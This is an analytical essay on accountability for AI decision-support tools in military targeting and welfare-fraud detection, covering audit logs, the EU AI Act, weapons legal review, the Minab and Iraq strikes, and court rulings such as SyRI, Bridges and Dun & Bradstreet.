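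With a good log, investigators can reconstruct a single case. They load the saved inputs into the old model version, check that it gives the original score, and then change one fact at a time to see how the score changes. The organisation must also save the original output, because some systems give different answers to the same input. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, warned a congressional hearing in September 2026 that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

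Many entries together can show a pattern that no single entry can. Suppose one unit's log contains 500 approvals, no refusals and a median viewing time of 20 seconds. The officers viewed at least half of the proposals for 20 seconds or less each, so they approved 250 possible strikes after about 83 minutes of viewing at most.

The absence of refusals is harder to interpret. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong and d is the share of wrong ones that officers catch, the probability of seeing no refusals is at most:

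(1 − p × d)⁵⁰⁰

If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, the chance that they approve 500 proposals in a row is about one in 700 million. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is about 13 per cent. Such a run of approvals therefore rules out careful reviewers working with a poor tool, but it could come from careful reviewers with a very good tool or from people who approve everything.

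An auditor could estimate how many wrong targets the officers approved by checking a random 50 of the 500 against new information. If five are wrong, the total is probably about 50, though it could be under 20 or over 100.

The auditor should also check the viewing times before concluding that the officers were careless. They may have studied each target in a briefing and opened the screen only to approve it, or an earlier team may have removed the bad proposals. A median can also hide 50 difficult cases that took an hour each. The auditor should compare viewing times with the expected harm. If officers spend 20 seconds on a strike with no expected deaths and the same time on one with 20 expected deaths, they are probably not adjusting their review to the stakes. Once staff know that supervisors monitor viewing times, however, some will leave the window open while they do something else.

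### Matching estimates with results

A log can also show the estimated and actual harm from each strike side by side, but the comparison is easy to get wrong when results are missing.

Suppose a log covers 200 strikes, each expected to kill three people. Investigators have established the results of 120 strikes and counted 612 deaths. Planners had expected 360 deaths from those 120, so the actual toll was 1.7 times the estimate. But if the software stores each missing result as zero, the log will show 612 deaths against 600 expected for all 200 strikes, and the estimates will appear to be off by only 2%.

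The 120 strikes may also be unrepresentative, because armies tend to investigate after somebody has reported deaths. That would make the estimates look worse than they are. An army can avoid this by choosing at random which strikes to investigate.

Splitting the results by building type can then reveal the cause. Say 90 of the strikes hit buildings that planners classed as offices and killed 297 people, compared with 270 expected. The other 30 hit shops and killed 315, compared with 90 expected. The estimates for offices were roughly right, but those for shops were far too low. An officer with a new proposal to strike a shop could then see that the estimate needs to rise sharply.

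A log can't give more help than that at the moment of decision, because entry 212 will have no result to record until the people in the building are dead.

### What the stated reason proves

Officers in a hurry may paste the same sentence into 500 log entries, or a computer could write a different one for each. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the US military's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

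If an army copied such drafts into its log, every entry could contain a well-written comparison of lives and military advantage that no person had made. An investigator would find better reasons than "civilian harm acceptable" but less evidence of human judgement. The log should therefore show who or what wrote each reason, and what the officer changed. This matters because, according to a Pentagon official who spoke to CNN, responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Even with these details, a log cannot record a comparison made only in the officer's head, or prove that he made one. He may sign a draft after thinking hard about it, or write his own paragraph to justify a decision he made in two seconds.

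### The European Union's logging rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the benefits agency's tool would normally be covered. Three articles contain the main duties:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
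- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its own control.

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

These duties were originally due to apply to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including benefits, from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

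The Act prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily traits. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The benefits agency could probably satisfy Article 12 without recording a caseworker's viewing time or reasons, or whether a suspended household was honest. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short. If the agency suspends payments in January and the household appeals in August, the agency may already have deleted the log, unless the purpose of the system or another law required it to keep the log longer.

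The officer's tool falls outside the Act because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public or a private body. If a police force used the same software to find suspects, the exclusion would not cover that use.

### The 2024 strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

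Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

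Both statements could be true, because investigators who never looked for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars had read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. It has not been proven that AI was used to help select the car.

If the strike record had included a field naming the software used to identify each target, anyone checking it could have answered the question in seconds. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of the underlying image analysis, has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help in a case like al-Rawi's only if somebody copied it into the strike record.

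### The school in Minab

More evidence has emerged about the missile attack on the elementary school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, though most of it comes from unnamed officials. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

They said the military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. The outdated listing went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

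The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials had told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had given Maven old data.

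All of them accept that the data was out of date, but they disagree about whether AI made the mistake more likely to reach a missile crew. Maven also stores and displays information that people have entered, so a target can pass through it without an AI model having chosen it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Nobody has published evidence that the AI's ranking of the site made a difference, either.

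Log entries could show whether a model had ranked the site, what date appeared beside the image and whether anybody opened it. But a log of Maven alone would not have contained the analyst's note, because the note never reached it. Even a record of earlier checks could have misled a reader. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The date of the image would have been a better warning than an entry such as "last reviewed in January", which would have looked reassuring.

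Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. UN investigators later concluded, in September 2026, that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

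The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike was still secret in October. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cited sources who said officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, although people familiar with it had described it as all but complete for months.

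### The Pentagon's data on civilian harm

An army can compare predictions with results only if someone investigates the results and stores them in a usable form. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm included plans for a shared database for this purpose. In May 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) reported on the database's status.

The Army had completed three of five planned test releases, and the platform was due to enter service on 1 October 2025. User testing found it unusable, with significant problems in its data management and interfaces, and the Army then stopped funding it. By September 2025, the senior committee in charge of the plan had not met since December 2024, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other posts.

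The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found that the Joint Staff had issued no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. Two commands could therefore investigate similar strikes differently and produce figures that can't be meaningfully combined. The Joint Staff had not defined how certain a commander must be before treating a target as identified, either, so the word "confirmed" might reflect different levels of certainty in different log entries.

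The Pentagon disputes part of the inspector general's report. The under secretary for policy said the department was complying with the law and didn't need a new plan to ensure it, and the Joint Staff challenged several findings. The inspector general left both recommendations open. By contrast, a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the report a "whitewash" in an article by The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, but says many of the findings match earlier research by the group CIVIC.

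The evaluation helps explain why the Pentagon may struggle to say how accurate its strikes are. On the day the report became public, according to The Intercept, the top American commander in the Iran war said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The evaluation does not show that a working database would have saved the school, because it ended five months before the Minab strike and did not examine AI. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns that Britain's defence ministry also fails to record civilian harm as it plans for more autonomous targeting.

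### Secrecy, privacy and cost

An enemy who obtained entry 212 would learn which phones the army monitors and perhaps which features raise a match score. An army has good reason to keep those fields secret, but much less reason to hide whether AI contributed to a strike that killed civilians, or the yearly totals of deaths its planners predicted and later counted.

US law requires the Pentagon to report annually on civilian casualties, but not to say whether AI contributed. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement, Military Times reports. A yes-or-no answer may soon be of little use, because nearly every target file will have involved AI. The reports would be more informative if the Pentagon specified whether AI had found the target, ranked it or estimated the harm.

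Families have another reason to want disclosure. Al-Rawi's brother received a condolence letter that did not explain how the strike happened. Amnesty International USA (2026) has demanded the truth and reparations for the families in Minab. In October, Congress was considering a narrower measure, a House provision that would give one committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. Lawmakers could then read the report without the public or the families seeing any of it.

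The benefits agency has less need for secrecy, but its log raises more privacy problems. The log would contain people's incomes and perhaps their illnesses, along with a second-by-second record of each caseworker's day. Data protection law may require the agency to delete some of this, but deleting an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering. The agency can instead keep the personal details in a separate file and put only their hash in the chain, so that deleting the file leaves the chain intact. It should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number along with the file. Otherwise somebody could try every plausible income until one produced the same hash.

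Storing text takes little effort compared with finding out what happened. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck in the first month of the war at 13,000. At two working days per strike, one person would need about 118 years to investigate them all. A random sample of 130 would take a little over a year and could estimate an error rate of 10 per cent to within about five percentage points. The investigators in Iran would have to rely largely on images and local reports, and some results would remain unknown. By contrast, the benefits agency could telephone 130 households in a few weeks.

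## Checks by legal reviewers, auditors and courts

An officer can't investigate 130 earlier strikes before approving the next one, and a caseworker can't audit the software that scored a household. Both can rely on others with more time and access, such as military lawyers, regulators or courts.

An officer who sees "legally reviewed" on the screen has to trust that the reviewers saw realistic test results and that nobody who wanted the tool in service pressured them. The officer also has to trust that the reviewers asked whether the tool's recommendations would be lawful, not just whether its data was secure, and that neither the tool nor its use has changed since the review.

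### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry, who rely on technical specifications, test results and a description of the intended use. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, the reviewers need to consider normal and expected use but not every possible misuse. The state does not have to publish the result.

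The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the duty to review also binds such states as customary law, though other scholars dispute this.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets, because the Protocol does not define "means or method of warfare". On a narrow reading, the duty does not cover such software, because a person decides to attack and a weapon that the state has already reviewed does the damage. Maps and spreadsheets also help officers plan attacks, and few people would call them means of warfare. On a broad reading, the way an army selects its targets is a method of warfare, and a tool that proposes hundreds of targets a day changes that method. Assaad and Dorsey include decision-support systems in the reviews they call for.

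The broad reading fits the text better, since Article 36 would not need to mention methods if it covered only munitions. But it needs a limit, or lawyers would have to review even ordinary office software such as word processors. One sensible test is whether the software's output contributes directly to decisions about whom or what to attack. The officer's tool would meet that test. A state that prefers the narrow reading can still review such a tool voluntarily, and its commanders must take precautions under either reading.

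Updates are a problem even for states that review these systems. Suppose the reviewers approved version 4.1 after 3,000 clean scenario tests, and the developer then retrains the model. Repeating the tests would probably expose a violation rate of 0.1 per cent. If the rate were 0.01 per cent, the tests would have only a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one violation. And if a full review takes three weeks while the developer issues an update every week, the army will never use a version that its lawyers have reviewed.

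Assaad and Dorsey suggest that AI systems that make these recommendations may need continuous or repeated review. An army could keep this manageable by leaving the system unchanged between reviews, or by sorting updates by risk, so that lawyers would review a retrained classifier but not a new map colour.

A system's use can also change while its software stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video. Operators experimented with it and later repurposed it for targeting. Lawyers who had approved the video tool would not have examined its use in targeting. The version number would not show such a change, so somebody has to tell the reviewers.

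States have also made a weaker, non-binding promise in the political declaration on military AI. According to West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, the declaration calls for development methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. An internal auditor may find serious faults, but people outside the armed forces still have to trust the auditor's account.

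An approval is more useful to the officer if the reviewers attach conditions. The conditions in this example are invented:

| Condition of the approval | What the officer finds | Does the approval cover the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1 only | Version 4.2 | No |
| Aerial images no more than two days old | Image 26 days old | No |
| At least ten minutes' examination | 20 seconds so far | Not yet |

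The officer can compare these entries without understanding the software, and the comparison shows that the reviewers' approval does not support this strike. Even if all three conditions were met, the officer would still have to judge whether three deaths were excessive.

### Assessments under the EU's AI Act

For systems like the benefits tool, the AI Act provides for a conformity assessment of the product and a fundamental-rights impact assessment of how a particular organisation will use it.

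| | Conformity assessment | Fundamental-rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs it | The developer | The agency that uses the tool |
| When | Before the tool goes on the market or into service, and after a substantial modification | Before first use, with updates when relevant facts change |
| Evidence | Technical documentation, including test results, and the developer's quality management system | The developer's instructions, the agency's own procedures, and the groups of people likely to be affected |
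| What it should establish | That the tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, logging and human oversight | Which harms the use could cause, who would oversee the tool, and what the agency would do if harm occurred |
| What the assessor may not see | How this agency's caseworkers will use the scores | The code and the training data |

The EU's AI Act lets developers of benefits tools assess their own products. It requires an independent body to do the assessment only for some systems that use biometric data, such as faces. A CE mark on a benefits tool would therefore mean that the developer had declared the tool compliant, not that an inspector had tested it.

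The agency must send the results of its impact assessment to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. That authority can demand documentation and training data from the developer, and source code if other checks are not enough. These powers matter most after something has gone wrong, since the authority does not have to approve each tool before an agency starts using it. The two assessment duties, like the logging duties, are due to apply to benefits tools from December 2027.

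An agency could complete the impact assessment without learning much. It might list "wrongful suspension" under "risks" and "a caseworker reviews every case" under "measures". Both entries would be true even if the tool flagged 4,900 honest households and caseworkers cleared only 40 per cent of them. The authority should ask for those two numbers.

The Act does not require the agency to conclude that its use of the tool is proportionate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer by requiring organisations to assess whether high-risk data processing is necessary and proportionate. But that assessment covers the collection and analysis of the household's data, not the decision to suspend its payments.

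### An assurance case for the benefits tool

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often use a more demanding format called an *assurance case*. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) quote a definition of it as "a collection of verifiable claims, arguments, and evidence" showing that a system meets its requirements. They propose using the format for AI ethics, partly because the usual checklists consist of yes-or-no questions with little further detail. In their version, users' concerns determine the claims, and ethics experts or regulators check the evidence.

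A developer might claim that "this tool does not recommend disproportionate suspensions". To support this, the developer might argue that the agency has a legitimate aim, that every suspension the tool recommends meets three further conditions, and that the evidence is still current.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The household is not entitled to the money | Investigations of a random sample of flagged households | Only 27 per cent of them were committing fraud |
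| 2. No gentler measure would do | A proof that the tool cannot recommend suspension until a letter has gone unanswered for two weeks | The letter may have gone to an old address |
| 3. The loss is not too heavy a burden for this household (**weakest link**) | None | The tool has no information about rent, savings or illness |
| 4. The evidence applies to the version in use | Version records and repeated tests | The developer may not have announced an update |

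The first sub-claim is false at present, but the agency can try to fix this by raising the threshold or finding better data, and can measure whether the change worked. The third sub-claim would remain unsupported even if every flagged household were fraudulent. The agency could give the tool information about rent and illness, with some loss of privacy, but somebody would still have to decide how much hardship is too much. The developer should claim only that the tool never recommends suspension before a letter has gone unanswered, and let the caseworker judge the household's hardship.

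Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. Suppose the agency fixes sub-claim 1, and an assessor is then 95 per cent confident in each of sub-claims 1, 2 and 4. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. If sub-claim 3 is only 50 per cent likely to be true, the chance that the whole case holds falls to 43 per cent. A report that listed the three strong results and omitted sub-claim 3 would look much more convincing.

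Zhou and Chen point out that developers revise machine-learning systems repeatedly, so somebody must keep the assurance case up to date. They demonstrate how to build a case for software that shortlists job applicants, but a single example cannot establish whether organisations that build assurance cases harm fewer people.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

A court usually acts only after somebody has complained, but it can ask questions that the developer and the user would rather not answer. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerned a system much like the benefits tool. The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment by linking files from several public bodies. The law allowed SyRI to process 17 categories of data. Several civil society organisations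 and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them.

SyRI's risk model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for the less probable ones, and ignored cases that scored below a cut-off. Examples in the law's drafting history included a bank balance that had grown very quickly in a year, and several lock-up garages combined with many newly registered vehicles. Government analysts looked for false positives among the remaining cases. The system then produced a "risk report" on each person it flagged as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

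The state described the SyRI model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but refused to disclose it because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges said they could not assess whether the description was correct. They assumed that SyRI was not yet using deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

The judges then examined the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing uncontested estimates of at least half a billion euros in welfare fraud alone. They also considered SyRI suitable in principle. The law failed because it did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives.

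The judges gave the lack of verifiability heavy weight in this balance. Nobody outside the government could see which indicators the model used or how officials had validated them, so people could hardly defend themselves against a report. The authorities had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased connections based on poverty or an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards removed this risk. Analysts searched for false positives, but this did not satisfy the judges because the method of making the final selection was also secret.

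An independent check beforehand might have helped, but the law did not provide for a full one. Each public body decided whether its own data was necessary, and nobody independent reviewed all the linked files together. The body that advised on projects was made up of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out a data protection assessment when it prepared the law and argued that it did not need one for each project, even though it had launched only five projects. The Hague District Court did not accept this argument without further explanation.

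The judges ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal. The judges did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and they said that risk profiling was not unlawful in itself. They required insight into the risk model or other legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of it, but did not order the state to publish the model. A government could therefore try to keep a model secret from the public while letting an independent body inspect it, though the judges did not decide whether that would be enough.

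### Facial recognition in South Wales

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered software that the police used to find people on a watchlist. The software compared each face filmed in a public place with the list. According to the court's media summary, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020), the software deleted images that did not match and alerted an operator, usually a police officer, to those that did. Edward Bridges challenged the practice after cameras had scanned him twice, once at a protest.

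A lower court dismissed Bridges' claim in 2019. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) reports that the appeal judges upheld three of his five grounds. They found that the rules gave the police too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. They rejected his argument that the use was disproportionate, because they considered the effect on him slight and thought that weighing it against the benefits required judgement rather than calculation.

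The remaining successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might lead to discrimination. Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, said nobody could determine whether the software was biased without knowing the demographic make-up of the faces used to train it, which the manufacturer would not disclose. An expert on the other side disagreed, and the Court of Appeal declined to decide who was right. It held that the police had breached the duty because the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias.

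The police had pointed out that an officer checked every match. The Court of Appeal replied that people also misidentify faces, and that the check did not resolve the complaint that the force had failed to obtain information about the software.

The force's statistics did not show whether the software was biased, because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. Suppose cameras scan 40,000 white people and 10,000 black people, and each group produces 40 false alerts. The error rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.4 per cent, so black people are four times as likely to trigger a false alert. If the police have deleted the other images without counting them by group, they see only 40 false alerts in each group and may conclude that the software treats everyone equally. Deletion protected people's privacy, as the Court of Appeal recognised, but the software still needed to be tested for bias.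 A force could protect privacy and check for bias by testing the software on volunteers.

In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) present the Bridges case as an answer to whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. The police had to investigate whether the software was biased, even though the manufacturer refused to share its data, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was. A benefits agency in Britain therefore could not safely defend itself in court by saying that its supplier had declined to answer.

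### What an affected person must be told

An explanation can be a legal right. The EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company cited trade secrecy and told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered the information sufficient.

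CK went to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert said she would need her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check that this information was true, the expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU court whether the GDPR required the company to disclose all of this.

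The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that people can state their view and contest the decision. A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, would not be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person affected how far different data would have changed the result.

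The benefits agency could give the household such an explanation: "Your score was 87, and we investigate scores above 80. The main reason was a rise in your income in March. Without it, your score would have been 42." This would be much more useful to the household than the Shapley formula, because the household could respond with its redundancy letter.

A short explanation is harder to verify than the full calculation. CK could see that something was wrong because the score she received contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation that fitted the result would have been harder to detect. If a company claims that the information contains a trade secret, it must submit that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025), and CK would then have to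 trust the judges instead of the company.

The right to this explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier EU ruling, described in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, interpreted this broadly. A credit score can count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer somebody a contract. By that reasoning, a household could probably claim the right if caseworkers approved nearly every score in 20 seconds. But if a caseworker properly examined the file and then suspended the payments, the agency could argue that the right did not apply, even if the score had prompted the review.

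Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person has the final say, anyone seriously affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to what the household needs because it covers the suspension as well as the score. But the explanation comes after the decision, when the rent may already be overdue.

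### Forbidding what nobody can check

A critic could object that these procedures all examine a system or an organisation instead of the particular recommendation. Lawyers may have approved the targeting tool, but the officer using it still doesn't know who is in the building. The judges in *Bridges* did not examine whether any particular facial recognition match was correct.

The criticism is correct but incomplete, and approval can make matters worse if users take it as a reason to check less. But outside assessors can stop an organisation from using a system whose recommendations nobody can check, which the officer and the caseworker usually can't do. After the SyRI judgment, caseworkers did not have to work out which of SyRI's risk reports were reliable, because there was no longer a legal basis for producing them.

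Courts also have a reason to examine procedures. *PSED* (Goudie, 2020) reports that the Court of Appeal in Bridges said good procedures are more likely to lead to better-informed decisions and that they make authorities accountable whatever the outcome. Both the Dutch and the British judges treated missing evidence as a failure by the authority. If they had instead required proof that a recommendation was wrong, an authority could have protected itself by keeping the model secret or never testing it.

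Human Rights Watch applies a similar idea to war in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN. It argues that the law requires those who plan attacks to anticipate the effects of the methods they use, which they can do only if they know how a system will behave in the circumstances of the attack. Simulations and field tests show this only in part, and opaque software makes it hard to see where failures might begin. On this argument, an army that uses a system without understanding it well enough cannot comply with the law, whether or not civilians die in a particular strike. The organisation calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place.

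West is more optimistic. The existing literature convinces her that armed forces can follow the law at least as well with AI as with other modern technology. She thinks commanders need predictable systems, training in how to use them, and discipline.

The two positions depend partly on how much understanding is enough. Few officers could explain how a guided missile's electronics work, but they can rely on it if tests have shown how often and how far it misses. The same should be true of a targeting tool with well-measured error rates, as long as the army uses it in conditions like those of the tests. Human Rights Watch's argument is much more persuasive about a tool whose error rate nobody knows, or one tested in a different war. The organization warns in its briefing that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

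The argument also depends on what other information the officer has. If a patrol has just confirmed that the building is a command post and that its only occupants are soldiers, the officer can judge the strike without understanding why the software proposed it. Human Rights Watch worries about the more common situation, in which the officer has little except the software's output and so applies the law to an account of the facts that he or she cannot check. Armies often create this situation by demanding faster decisions. The briefing argues that they cannot then use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

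Banning a tool can also do harm. An army's analysts might make more mistakes without it. A benefits agency without software might return to anonymous tips, which can also be wrong or prejudiced. Anyone who wants to ban a tool because nobody can verify its recommendations should also ask whether anyone could verify whatever would replace it.

Narrower prohibitions can avoid some of these drawbacks. An agency could forbid caseworkers to suspend payments unless the file contains evidence other than the score, such as a bank record. The caseworker can check that in a minute. The Dutch law barred officials from using a risk report as the sole basis for enforcement, but The Hague District Court found that the report had a significant effect on the person's private life. The agency's rule would therefore reduce the harm from a wrong score but not remove it, because an honest household would still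 face an investigation.

An equivalent rule for the officer might forbid any strike that rests only on a match score, but nobody outside the armed forces could easily enforce it. Bridges and CK could go to court and wait for a ruling, but the people in the building will not know that a recommendation exists. Only the army's own lawyers and commanders can stop the strike before it happens. Assaad and Dorsey want them to require companies to demonstrate compliance before a purchase, and to reject systems that cannot support lawful use.
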